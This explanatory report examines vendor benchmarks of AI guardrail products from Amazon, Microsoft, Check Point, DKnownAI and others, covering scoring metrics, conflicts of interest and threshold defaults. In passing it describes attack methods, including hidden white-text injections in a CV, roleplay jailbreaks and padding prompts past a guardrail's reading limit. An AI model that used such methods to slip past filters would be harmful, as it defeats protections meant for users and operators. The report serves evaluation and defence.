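# Vendor benchmarks of AI safety products: conflicts of interest, default settings and the limits of comparison

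## What guardrail products do and how a test scores them

A guardrail is a software product that sits outside an AI model, inspects its inputs and outputs, and flags or blocks those that look like attacks, forbidden content or leaks. The buyers are mostly companies that build chatbots and other applications on large language models, which generate text from a written prompt and power products such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse bad requests, but the training sometimes fails, and a guardrail adds a second line of defence that works with any model. Many sellers publish tests that run several guardrails on the same prompts and rank the seller's own product first. Such a ranking means little unless the reader knows what the products had to detect and how the tester counted hits and false alarms.

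### One request, step by step

When a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can still return a pair of shoes, a guardrail checks her message before the model answers. In Amazon's product, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the shop sets up one or more policies, such as those for harmful content, forbidden topics or personal data, and the guardrail checks the message against all of them in parallel. If the message triggers any policy, the customer sees a prepared refusal instead of the model's answer.

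Her question is harmless, so it passes. The application then looks up the shop's returns policy and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This creates a second route to the model, because anyone who can add text to the shop's documents can get it into a prompt. A retrieval check therefore screens the passages. In the documentation page *Guard API Endpoint*, the security company Check Point advises customers with a fixed document collection to screen each document once, when they add it, to save time on later requests. Other set-ups combine the checks on the question and the retrieved text. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test laboratory SecureIQLab's plan for comparing guardrails, describes a test environment in which the application sends both to the guardrail together.

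The model now writes its answer, and the output check inspects it. Amazon's guardrail replaces an offending answer with the prepared refusal or masks the sensitive part, such as another customer's phone number. It passes clean answers on unchanged. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes two more checks. One keeps a long conversation on its permitted course, and the other covers tool calls, the commands a model acting as an agent uses to do things like issue a refund. Input and output checks are the most common.

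Most of these positions are optional. Check Point recommends one screening call after the model has answered and before the customer sees the answer, with an earlier check on the input as an option. A tester who sends that product only prompts, without the model's answers, is measuring the optional input check and not the recommended one.

### Four jobs under one name

Sellers advertise catching prompt injection more than any other function. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025), an academic test from the University of Edinburgh, uses a definition from earlier research in which an attacker manipulates the data an application handles so that the application carries out the attacker's task instead of its own. The attacker's instruction can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or hidden in other material the model reads (indirect injection). For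 example, a job applicant might put white text on the white page of a CV, telling the screening model to pick this candidate.

A jailbreak targets the model's safety training. The attacker may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or forbid it to use refusal phrases. Harmful-content filtering looks for hate speech, violence, sexual material or self-harm, whether or not anyone has tried to trick the model. Data leakage may not involve an attacker. Lakera's *Data Leakage Prevention* gives the examples of a user who types in personal details and an application that retrieves a document nobody knew contained them.

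These jobs overlap, and each vendor defines them for itself. Check Point's *Prompt Defense* does not count "Give me the secret" as an attack, because the prompt does harm only if the model holds a secret, and Check Point thinks developers should not give it one. A tester who labels that prompt an attack will record a miss when the product lets it through, though Check Point considers that correct. Yet Check Point does count a request to summarise a text but skip the part in brackets as an injection, because it partly overrides the application's instructions. A tester who labels that request harmless, as many people would, will record a false alarm when the product flags it.

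Marketing material hides most of the differences in what guardrail products do. Palit and Woods found 13 tools in 2024. Vendors claimed that all of them stop prompt injection and explicitly claimed that nine also moderate harmful content. A single ranking of such tools can depend on the mix of test cases, even though the similar claims make the tools look comparable. In a hypothetical test set of 80 injections and 20 leaked card numbers, a product that catches 95% of injections and nothing else scores 76%, while a product that catches every card number and nothing else scores 20%. With 20 injections and 80 card numbers, the same two products score 19% and 80%, which reverses their ranking.

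Palit and Woods's own data show something similar, even among products marketed for the same jobs. One batch of their attacks came from HouYi, a program that writes injections fitted to a particular application, and another from Garak, which in their test produced mainly jailbreaks and encoded prompts. Lakera Guard missed 22% of the HouYi prompts, while an open-source rival, LLM Guard, missed 46%. On the Garak prompts the ranking reversed, with Lakera Guard missing 42% and LLM Guard only 2%. The reversal disappeared when the researchers put each application's standing instructions in front of the prompts, and Lakera Guard then led on both batches. They also warn that the breakdown by type of attack has low statistical power.

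Testers can deal with the problem by reporting each job separately. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, which compares a product named DKnownAI Guard with three competitors, at least separates threats to an agent from requests for harmful content. Mozilla.ai was more candid in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which tested prompt-injection detectors and general-purpose judge models on risks specific to agents and acknowledged that they were not built for that purpose. SecureIQLab's plan has 24 attack scenarios, including floods of requests and invented academic citations. A product that only detects injections cannot catch either of these, so its total score under such a plan would partly measure how many jobs it was designed to do.

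### The products and their owners

Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on 20 November 2026. The large cloud companies sell Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety Prompt Shields and Google Cloud Model Armor, while Akamai, Cloudflare and Fortinet sell guardrails alongside their network security. Larger firms have bought several of the start-ups that appear in older comparisons. Check Point now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails, and F5 (2025) finished buying CalypsoAI in September 2025 and introduced F5 AI Guardrails. SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, and Cato Networks bought Aim Security, as Otto reported for CyberScoop. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and uses its technology in Prisma AIRS, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*. Protect AI's open-source tool, LLM Guard, has had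 no maintainer since July 2026. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, told Zorz (2026) that gateways and model providers will absorb stand-alone injection detection (*Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). Vendors that compete in a test may also be commercial partners. Amazon's customers, for example, can run Check Point's checks inside an Amazon service, according to EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (1 December 2026).

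### Counting hits and false alarms

A test needs two piles of items, harmful and harmless, and a rule for what counts as flagged. Some products return a plain yes or no. Others return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold. With the rule in place, every item falls into one of four boxes. Here is an invented result for 400 prompts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 190 | 10 | 200 |
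| Harmless prompts | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags: 190 of 200, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags: 20 of 200, or 10%. (Some testers report the reverse, 90%, as the true negative rate.) Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. The guardrail raised 210 alarms and 190 were real, which makes 90%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

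F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.93 for this table. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a product needs to do well on both to get a high F1.

All four numbers look good, but two of them depend on the tester's decision to make half the prompts attacks, a far higher share than in real traffic. Palit and Woods concede that their own set of 500 prompts, 76% of them attacks, inverts the real distribution, in which the vast majority of prompts are benign.

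Put the same guardrail in front of 100,000 real requests and assume, for illustration, that one in 1,000 is an attack. There are then 100 attacks, of which the guardrail flags 95. There are 99,900 harmless requests, and it flags 10% of those too, which is 9,990. The shop's security team gets 10,085 alarms, and 95 of them are real. Precision has fallen from 90% to just under 1%, and F1 from 0.93 to 0.02, though recall and the false positive rate have not moved. In general, with base rate *b* (the share of all traffic that is harmful), recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

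precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When attacks are rare, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. If one request in 100 were an attack, precision would still be only about 9%. For half the alarms to be real when one request in 1,000 is an attack, the guardrail would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in the table.

Few buyers would accept this many false alarms, though the harm depends on how they handle alarms. If a person reviews each one, that person reads about 106 alarms for every real attack. If the guardrail blocks requests automatically, one in ten harmless customer requests goes unanswered.

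Sellers advertise much better figures. When Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, it cited detection above 98% and false positives below 0.5%, according to SalesTechStar's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Deliver End-to-End AI Security for Enterprises*. If the rates were exactly 98% and 0.5%, and one request in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in six would be real. Many security teams could work with that rate. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the lower false positive rate, which removes about 9,500 false alarms per 100,000 requests, while the three extra points of recall catch only three more attacks.

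Any of these measures can mislead on its own. When Palit and Woods had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an ordinary chatbot model, sort their prompts into malicious and benign, it earned the highest F1 in that run, 0.90, but wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. On traffic with one attack in 1,000, only about one in 470 of its alarms would be real. In the same run, the canary scanner in LangKit, an open-source toolkit, had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms, but its recall was 0.13, meaning it missed 87% of the attacks. Even the perfect precision rests on only 121 harmless prompts. A product with a true false positive rate of 2.4% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them, and at a large company that rate would affect many customers. Plain accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, is the most misleading measure on real traffic, because a product that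 never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when one item in 1,000 is an attack.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test uses. A guardrail can easily recognize a question about shoes as harmless. SecureIQLab plans to use harder prompts, such as 16-digit numbers that are not payment cards and security training material that discusses prompt injection. Such prompts are common at banks and software companies, so a rate measured on small talk is a poor guide to how often a guardrail would block legitimate traffic there.

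### Who publishes comparisons, and what they earn

Test laboratories earn fees from vendors for commissioned tests. In a self-funded test, the laboratory bears the cost and may earn it back later. SecureIQLab does this by selling vendors the right to use their results in marketing, under a plan written to a standard of the anti-malware testing body AMTSO. Academics gain publications and reputation, but usually earn nothing from product sales. Directories can sell placement, which CyberSecTools' *AI Security Gateway™ vs Check Point Lakera* promises always to label. Consultancies charge for advice on what to buy and often for installing it, so a comparison brings in clients whichever product wins. Resellers earn a margin only on the products they stock. Sellers of guardrails have the most direct interest, since ranking first in their own comparison brings in customers. Future AGI's *Best AI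 Agent Guardrails Platforms in 2026* compares six tools, ranks Future AGI's own first, and finds that each of the other five fits "a narrower slot".

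## Comparisons published by companies that sell a guardrail

Rankings like Future AGI's often omit the details needed to check them. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* provides more of them. Qi Li and ten colleagues at Beijing Caizhi Tech, the company behind DKnownAI Guard, published it in April 2026. They compared their product with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and Lakera Guard, and concluded that it performed best overall. They also published the raw counts and scoring rules, so readers can judge how well the results support that ranking.

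### DKnownAI Guard and three rivals

The testers drew 1,018 prompts at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. One collection comes from an online game whose players write prompt injections, and another consists of toxic questions. The original labels marked every prompt as malicious or harmful, so there were no harmless prompts for measuring false alarms. The testers therefore reviewed all 1,018 by hand and relabelled 166 as harmless because they judged that these posed no actual threat in real business use, which left 852 labelled as harmful. They then sent every prompt to all four products.

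| Product | Harmful prompts blocked (of 852) | Recall | Harmless prompts allowed (of 166) | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 | 96.5% | 150 | 90.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 812 | 95.3% | 145 | 87.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 743 | 87.2% | 149 | 89.8% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 715 | 83.9% | 142 | 85.5% |

DKnownAI Guard ranked first on true negatives by one prompt, correctly classifying 150 of the 166 harmless prompts to Amazon's 149. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 85% to 94%, which includes even the rate of last-placed Azure. The testers nonetheless write that the figure demonstrates their product's "superior ability" to recognise deceptive borderline cases.

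The lead over Lakera on recall is ten prompts, or 1.2 percentage points. A simple check treats the two products as if each had faced its own random sample, and divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recall rates, *p* is their average and *n* is 852. This gives a z of about 1.2, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Two equally good products would show a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. The leads over Amazon (79 prompts, z about 7) and Azure (107 prompts) are far too large to be explained by chance. On true negatives, even the difference between first and last place is not statistically significant (z about 1.3).

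This check throws information away, though, because both products saw the same prompts. A prompt that both catch, or both miss, is no evidence about which is better. Only the disagreements count, and McNemar's test uses only those:

z = (*c* − *b*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

In this formula *c* is the number of harmful prompts that DKnownAI Guard caught and Lakera missed, and *b* is the number that Lakera caught and DKnownAI Guard missed. The published totals, 30 misses for DKnownAI Guard and 40 for Lakera, fix *c* − *b* at 10 but don't determine *b* + *c*. If Lakera also missed all 30 prompts that DKnownAI Guard missed, *b* is 0, *c* is 10 and *z* is 3.2, which is strong evidence of a real lead. If the two products had no misses in common, *b* is 30, *c* is 40 and *z* is 1.2 again. *z* passes 1.96 only if they share at least 22 misses. A file with the four verdicts for each prompt would show how many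 they share, but the paper gives only the totals.

The comparison depends on the labels as much as on the arithmetic. The testers do not report how many people reviewed each prompt, how often the reviewers agreed or whether they could see the products' results. The testers list relabelling before the API calls, so there may have been no results yet. Even if the reviewers saw no results, reviewers at the company that trains DKnownAI Guard may use the same definition of harm that was used to train it.

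The table's results can be recalculated using the original labels, which class all 1,018 prompts as harmful, so every block is a hit. DKnownAI Guard then has 838 hits, Lakera 833, Amazon 760 and Azure 739. The order on recall is the same with either set of labels, but the relabelling increases DKnownAI Guard's lead over Lakera from five prompts to ten. The relabelling also supplied every prompt behind the first place on true negatives.

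Those 166 prompts are also an unusual sample of harmless traffic, since each had looked harmful to somebody. The testers acknowledge this and blame the low true negative rates on the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", but in their conclusion they attribute Azure's low rate to "a common deficiency in current security guardrails". The test included no ordinary customer messages, so a false alarm on one borderline prompt in ten is weak evidence of how often any of these products would block a routine question.

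The test may also have less to do with agents than its title promises. The testers emphasise attacks such as the abuse of an agent's tools, but the procedure they describe involves no agent and no tools, and they report one combined score for agent threats and harmful content. They describe one of their eight sources, *CSSBench* (2026), as a "contextual jailbreak benchmark", but it tests how small Chinese language models cope with attack patterns specific to Chinese. Such prompts might favour a Chinese company's product, but the size of any advantage is unknown because the testers don't give the number of prompts from each source. Other sources may have helped Lakera. Check Point's *Evaluation Datasets* recommends three of the eight to customers who want to try Lakera's product, so its developers presumably know them well.

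### Four rules for what counts as a block

The four products return results in different forms, so the testers needed an output mapping, a rule that converts each result to "blocked" or "allowed". They publish their mapping in an appendix, which few sellers do, and the mapping treats the products differently.

| Product | What the testers counted as a block | Seller's default | Effect compared with the default |
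|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | A detected attack, or any harmful content with severity above zero | Medium severity and above for content | Higher recall, lower true negative rate |
| Lakera | Only the two highest of five confidence levels | The four highest | Lower recall, higher true negative rate |
| Amazon | Any filter that triggers, at an unstated strength | Medium for content, high for attacks | Unknown |
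| DKnownAI Guard | Any of three alert statuses | Not stated | Unknown |

Azure rates harmful content by severity. By default, Microsoft sets the filters on text models in its catalogue to act at medium severity and above. Customers who call the stand-alone service can choose another threshold, but the "above zero" rule is the strictest possible and can only add blocks compared with a higher threshold. The rule may therefore partly explain why Azure came last on true negatives. Azure's recall was also the lowest of the four, and it would probably have been even lower at medium severity.

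For Lakera, by contrast, the testers used a less sensitive setting than the default. Check Point's *Guard Results API Endpoint* lists five confidence levels, from L1 ("Confident") to L5 ("Unlikely"). Check Point's *Policies* gives the default threshold as L4, which flags anything from L1 to L4. The testers counted only L1 and L2. At the default, Lakera would have blocked at least 812 harmful prompts, and blocking just 11 of the 40 it missed would have put it first on recall. It would also have allowed at most 145 harmless prompts, and perhaps many fewer. However, Check Point calls L4 "Paranoid" and warns customers to expect many false positives unless they adjust it. A tester trying to be fair could reasonably pick L2, which the company calls "Balanced".

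Amazon's result is the hardest to interpret because it depends on which filter strength the testers used. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the product rates its confidence that each text is harmful, from none to high. The customer sets the filter strength, and a higher strength makes filtering more likely. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from a maker of cloud-management software, gives the console's defaults as medium for harmful content and high for prompt attacks. If the testers used those defaults, a higher setting could have caught more harmful content but also raised more false alarms. If they had set everything to high, 87.2% is close to the most the product could do on these prompts.

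Each of these choices trades recall against false alarms, so it helps a product on one measure and hurts it on the other. A first place in both columns therefore depends on the settings the testers chose for the rivals. Amazon would have led on true negatives if it had let through two more harmless prompts. A slightly lower filter strength might have achieved that, though with lower recall, and buyers would then have had to choose between higher recall and fewer false alarms, whereas the paper shows one product ahead on both.

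The same company's earlier comparison relied much more on its own definitions. In *DeepKnown-Guard*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their product with Qwen3Guard, a free safety classifier from Alibaba, on 4,100 risky queries. They reported recall of 99.5% for their product and 92.5% for Qwen3Guard. The test had no harmless queries, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Their product sorts queries into four classes, and they counted three of the four as risk, including one for contested topics such as whether the Opium Wars helped or harmed China's progress. As an example of a query that Qwen3Guard might miss, they describe someone asking how a 14-year-old cousin can recover wages that his employer has withheld. Li and colleagues think this question needs special handling because of privacy and compliance. A government office might agree, but Qwen3Guard lost points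 under a rule that Alibaba never adopted. The company's own model was also used as the judge. The 2026 paper is a clear improvement because it uses human labels, includes harmless prompts and publishes its mapping.

### How other sellers run their tests

Most sellers publish less. Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) compared the company's product with those of Amazon, Microsoft and, on some tasks, OpenAI and the evaluation tool Ragas. Fiddler's product came first on accuracy, speed and cost in every task. On jailbreaks it scored an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for Amazon and 0.87 for Microsoft. The company says the test data are public and absent from its training data, but it does not name the datasets or give the number of prompts. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the claim or tell whether the gap between 0.94 and 0.92 is larger than chance would produce.

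Fiddler also labels its scores "best F1" without defining the term. Normally it means that the tester tries every threshold on the test data and keeps the one with the highest F1. Fiddler's product returns a continuous score, while Fiddler notes that Amazon's and Azure's offer only low, medium and high. If Fiddler used this method, it had many more thresholds to choose from for its own product, and it chose after seeing the correct answers, whereas a customer has to set the threshold beforehand.

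Enkrypt AI, a security start-up, has published both a weak comparison and a fairly good one. In *Ensuring AI Safety and Compliance* (2024), a blog post on prompt injection, the company calls itself "the clear leader" over IBM, Microsoft and Amazon for comprehensive protection, but does not identify its test prompts or any product's settings. Four months later its researchers released a much fuller study, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 systems on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly ordinary or borderline prompts. Five of the systems were open-source guardrails, five were commercial services, and the other 12 were four general chatbot models, each run with three different instructions. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* reports every score, including the many on which rivals did best.

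On a set of long jailbreak prompts, Enkrypt's service scored a perfect 1.000, and no other system scored above 0.840. The researchers built this set themselves to exploit a weakness in many guardrails, which read only about the first few thousand words of a prompt. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by padding their prompts, but the set has a large effect on the overall ranking. Kumar and colleagues do not publish an average. The plain mean over the five attack sets puts Enkrypt's service first of the 22 systems, at 0.935. Without the long prompts, its mean is 0.919 and it drops to tenth, behind NVIDIA's open-source tool, another Enkrypt model and several chatbot models. It still leads the other four commercial services, and it answers in about a twentieth of a second, while some of the chatbot models need more than eight seconds.

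In the same tables, Azure scores an F1 of 0.010 on one attack set and a perfect 1.000 on three of the five sets of mostly harmless prompts. A filter that flagged almost nothing would score roughly the same. The cause could be a lenient threshold or the use of only one of Azure's detectors, but the study does not give the settings of the commercial services.

TrueFoundry has a different interest because it sells a gateway, software through which a company can send its requests to guardrails from several makers. In February 2026, Kumar tested other firms' products for TrueFoundry in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, using 400 home-made examples for each of three tasks. He ranked no TrueFoundry guardrail. He tested only one product on two of the tasks, so only the third, content moderation, allowed a comparison. On that task, OpenAI's filter scored well ahead of Azure's and Promptfoo's.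 Unlike most of these testers, Kumar gives confidence intervals, and those for the three filters do not overlap.

Kumar's examples carry a separate correct answer for each provider, because providers can legitimately disagree about borderline cases. This keeps a product from losing points over someone else's definition, as Qwen3Guard did, but it also means the products may not have been graded by quite the same standard. In the prompt-injection task, the guardrail Pangea had recall of 0.990 and precision of 0.750. With 200 attacks and 200 harmless prompts, those figures imply about 66 false alarms, a false positive rate of 33%. Kumar explains that he deliberately chose harmless prompts close to security topics, but his remark that Pangea will "occasionally" flag legitimate questions still understates a rate of one in three.

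### A seller that stayed out, and a benchmark built by others

Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, left the company's own product out of its ranking. Its 2025 study *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers set every safety filter to its strictest level and ran the same underlying model on all three platforms. They tested 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, choosing jailbreaks from a public benchmark that had each already worked against some model.

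| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 |

Strict settings make a filter more likely to catch attacks, but also more likely to block harmless requests. Platform 3 blocked 95 harmless mathematics questions, which a customer would presumably notice and fix by loosening the filter. Unit 42 reports that Platform 1 blocked 65 of 123 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for, so the platform's recall could be anywhere from 53% to 59%. Unit 42 does not name the platforms, so their owners cannot easily check or contest the results, and buyers cannot act on them.

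The study includes a measurement that sellers rarely offer, which is how often the model itself refuses jailbreaks when the input filters are off. It refused 109 of the 123, leaving 14 for the output filters, which stopped between 8 and 13 of them. A buyer might conclude that a well-trained model refuses most jailbreaks without help from a filter. On the same page, Palo Alto advertises its own AI security products before and after the findings. A reader who learns that the built-in filters miss some attacks is a likely customer for those products, even though none of the tables include them.

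IBM, by contrast, reported its rank on a test that others had designed. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez built GuardBench, which combines 40 datasets in five languages, and IBM credits it to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM Research announced in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. IBM did not choose the prompts, labels or measure, which removes much of what makes the DKnownAI result hard to interpret. The models on the list are also free to download, so sceptics can run them.

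The leaderboard covers 15 open models and none of the commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft or Check Point, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether IBM's models beat those services. Six of the 15 entries are IBM models in different sizes and versions, which makes it easier for IBM to fill six places. The best IBM model has an average F1 of 86.4, against 82.2 for the best NVIDIA model, and that gap is more informative than the number of places. The weakest IBM model scores 79.2, below both of NVIDIA's. IBM Research notes that only five of the 40 datasets were completely new, so the developers of any model on the list could have trained on the other 35.

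Here is how the comparisons line up on openness:

| Comparison | Seller's own product first? | Test data released? | Settings stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard, 2026 | Yes, on both measures | Sources named, but not the sample or new labels | Mapping yes, Amazon's strength no |
| Fiddler, 2025 | Yes, on every task | No, datasets unnamed | No |
| Enkrypt AI, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Kuamr and colleagues (Enkrypt AI), 2025 | On one of ten datasets | Several public sets, two new ones built in-house | For chatbot models, not for commercial services |
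| Kumar (TrueFoundry), 2026 | Not in the test | No | No |
| Unit 42, 2025 | Not in the test | Sources named | Strictest everywhere, platforms unnamed |
| IBM Research on GuardBench, 2025 | Yes | Public benchmark | Public test code |

### Where an interest can enter without a false number

The rankings in these comparisons could favour the company that paid for them even if every figure is correct. A tester makes a series of decisions before producing any results, and the company's financial interest can influence each one, intentionally or not.

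- The tester picks the field. Unit 42 compared cloud platforms with each other and left out the specialist guardrails that compete most directly with Palo Alto's.
- Developers build a product around the attacks they know about, and then tend to test it on those attacks. Enkrypt's perfect score on long prompts probably reflects good engineering, but a rival with a different speciality would have written a different test.
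- Somebody has to label the borderline prompts. If the labellers work for a seller, its product is likely to agree with them more often than a rival's does.
- A seller knows its own product's best configuration and has to learn the rivals' from their manuals. This favours the home product even when the testers do their honest best.
- Developers who see their product fail can repair it and run the test again, while the rivals stay as they were. None of the comparisons above reports how many runs came before the published one.
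- The choice of measure can decide the winner. Fiddler's "best F1" suits a product with a continuous score, and a test of recall alone suits whichever product flags most.
- Interest can also shape the conclusion when it has no effect on the scores. Kumar's first lesson is that "no single provider wins across all tasks", though no product in his test took part in more than one task. The lesson suits a company that sells access to many providers at once.
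- Finally, the seller decides whether to publish. Suppose four products are equally good and a seller runs five independent tests. Its product will come first in at least one of them with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%, and it can publish that one.

A table of results doesn't show most of these decisions. Drug companies face the same temptations, and researchers have measured how much sponsorship shifts the findings of drug studies.

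### What speaks for sellers' tests

Sellers see real attacks, which gives them an advantage over outsiders. Li and colleagues selected their training examples from more than 1.3 million risky dialogues that their company had collected over years of operation, and few academics have anything similar. Sellers also pay for work such as reviewing 1,018 prompts by hand or running 22 systems on ten datasets. A buyer who distrusts every seller's test will often find no other test of the products on the shortlist.

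Some of these companies publish enough for others to find faults in their comparisons. Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* announces that the company has released the dataset and code behind its index of guardrails, so a competitor who objects to the result can rerun the test with different settings. The DKnownAI paper is easy to criticise largely because it includes its counts and mapping. Fiddler's report is harder to criticise because it discloses much less, which is not a reason to trust it more.

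Sellers also publish results that do not favor their own products. Beijing Caizhi's testers concede that even their own product wrongly blocks about 10% of the harmless prompts, and Enkrypt's researchers published tables in which free software beats their paid service on several sets of attacks. Palo Alto's researchers reported that one cloud platform's filter stopped 91% of the jailbreaks and blocked only six harmless prompts in 1,000. Palo Alto sells an alternative to that filter, which gives it no reason to exaggerate the result.

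## How default and tuned settings change the result

Unit 42 set every cloud filter to its strictest level, while the DKnownAI testers used a more lenient setting for Lakera than its default. Such choices change a product's scores and can change which product ranks first.

### Thresholds and operating points

Most guardrails use a classifier to score each text, then compare the score with a threshold. Kumar and colleagues model the commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI this way. In their model, a text passes if its risk score is no higher than the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless texts. Some harmless texts score higher than some attacks, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

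An invented detector gives an idea of how much the threshold matters. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of attacks follow another, with an average of 2 and the same standard deviation. At a threshold *t*:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

recall = 1 − Φ(*t* − 2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*. A customer who will accept a false positive rate of 1% needs a threshold of 2.33. The average attack scores 2, so more than half of the attacks fall below the threshold, and recall is 37%. A customer who will accept 10% can lower the threshold to 1.28, which raises recall to 76%. Each pair of false positive rate and recall is an operating point, and all the possible pairs form the detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic)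 curve.

Now add a slightly weaker detector, which gives attacks an average score of 1.8.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall, better detector | Recall, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 10% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 30% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 56% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 76% | 70% |

The better detector has the higher recall in every row. But if a tester runs it at the 1% setting and the other at the 10% setting, the weaker detector will show the higher recall, 70% to 37%. If the tester also published the false positive rates, a careful reader would see the problem but still could not tell which detector is better, because each is ahead on one measure.

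The F1 ranking of two detectors can also reverse when the share of attacks changes, even if their settings stay the same. On a test set that is half attacks, the weaker detector at its 10% setting has an F1 of 0.78, and the better one at its 1% setting has 0.54. On traffic with 1% attacks, their scores at those settings are 0.12 and 0.32.

### Controls and defaults in four products

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Check Point all document how customers can adjust their filters. The controls have similar names but differ in what they measure and in whether a higher setting makes the filter stricter or looser. In this table, "default" means the setting a customer gets without changing anything, except for Google, where it means the starting point that Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends.

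| Product | What the control measures | Settings, strictest first | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | High, Medium, Low, None | Medium for harmful content, High for prompt attacks (in the console) |
| Google Model Armor | Confidence | Low and above, Medium and above, High | High for hate speech and harassment, Medium for prompt attacks |
| Azure content filters | Severity | Low, Medium, High, Off | Medium |
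| Azure Prompt Shields | Attack found or not | On, Off | On for users' own messages |
| Lakera Guard | Confidence | L4, L3, L2, L1 | L4, with every managed detector on |

The word "high" has opposite meanings in this table. At Amazon it is the strength of the filter, so High blocks everything the classifier rates as harmful with low, medium or high confidence. At Google it is the confidence the classifier must reach before it flags anything, so High flags the least. A tester who set all the cloud filters to "high" to treat them equally would compare Amazon's strictest setting with the most lenient ones at Google and Microsoft. In its documentation, Microsoft seems to mislabel the Low threshold as the "least restrictive setting", although it explains that this threshold flags content at low severity and higher, which makes it the strictest.

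Severity and confidence are also different quantities. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, which its default threshold lets through. A filter that measures confidence might classify the same sentence as an insult with high confidence and block it at every strength. Azure's threshold sets how severe content must be to be blocked, while Amazon's strength sets how high the classifier's confidence must be, so no setting on one product is exactly equivalent to a setting on the other.

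Azure's stand-alone service returns a severity number and lets the customer decide what to block. According to Microsoft, the number runs from 0 to 7, or customers can ask for a coarser scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, on which level 1 becomes 0. The choice of scale can change the result under a rule like that of the DKnownAI testers, who counted anything above zero as a block. On the full scale, a sentence about lions and tigers killing one another has a violence level of 1, so the rule blocks it. On the coarser scale, the sentence scores 0 and passes. LangWatch, which makes tools for evaluating AI applications, applies the same rule by default, setting the minimum severity for its Azure check to 1.

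Prompt Shields, Azure's detector for injections and jailbreaks, has no such scale. Microsoft says it returns a true-or-false result, and suggests that customers with too many false alarms log detections instead of blocking them, or exempt sources they trust. According to Microsoft, the default policies for OpenAI models on Azure include protection against injections in users' messages. Spotlighting, an extra defence that encodes retrieved documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy, is off by default, so a test of hidden instructions at default settings would leave it out.

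Two testers could both write that they "followed Google's documentation" and have tested quite different filters, because the documentation contains several possible defaults. One is the recommended starting point. Another is the value that applies when a developer leaves the confidence level unspecified, which Google Cloud's reference page for one programming library equates with "low and above", the strictest setting. The code examples also vary. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* set prompt-attack detection to High in its command-line example and to "medium and above" in its Python example, and did not configure that detector in its Java example. Between March and August 2026, Google changed an example on that page from "low and above" to High, the most lenient setting.

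Check Point's default is easier to identify but harder to use in a test of a single threat. If a request does not name a project, Check Point applies a policy that turns on all its managed detectors at L4, including those for personal data and unknown links. The link detector flags any web address outside the million most popular domains, unless the customer has put the domain on an allowed list. In a test of prompt injection, a harmless message with a link to a small bakery's website could count as a false alarm even if the injection detector had scored it correctly. A tester can avoid this by reading each detector's result separately, but would then no longer be testing the default.

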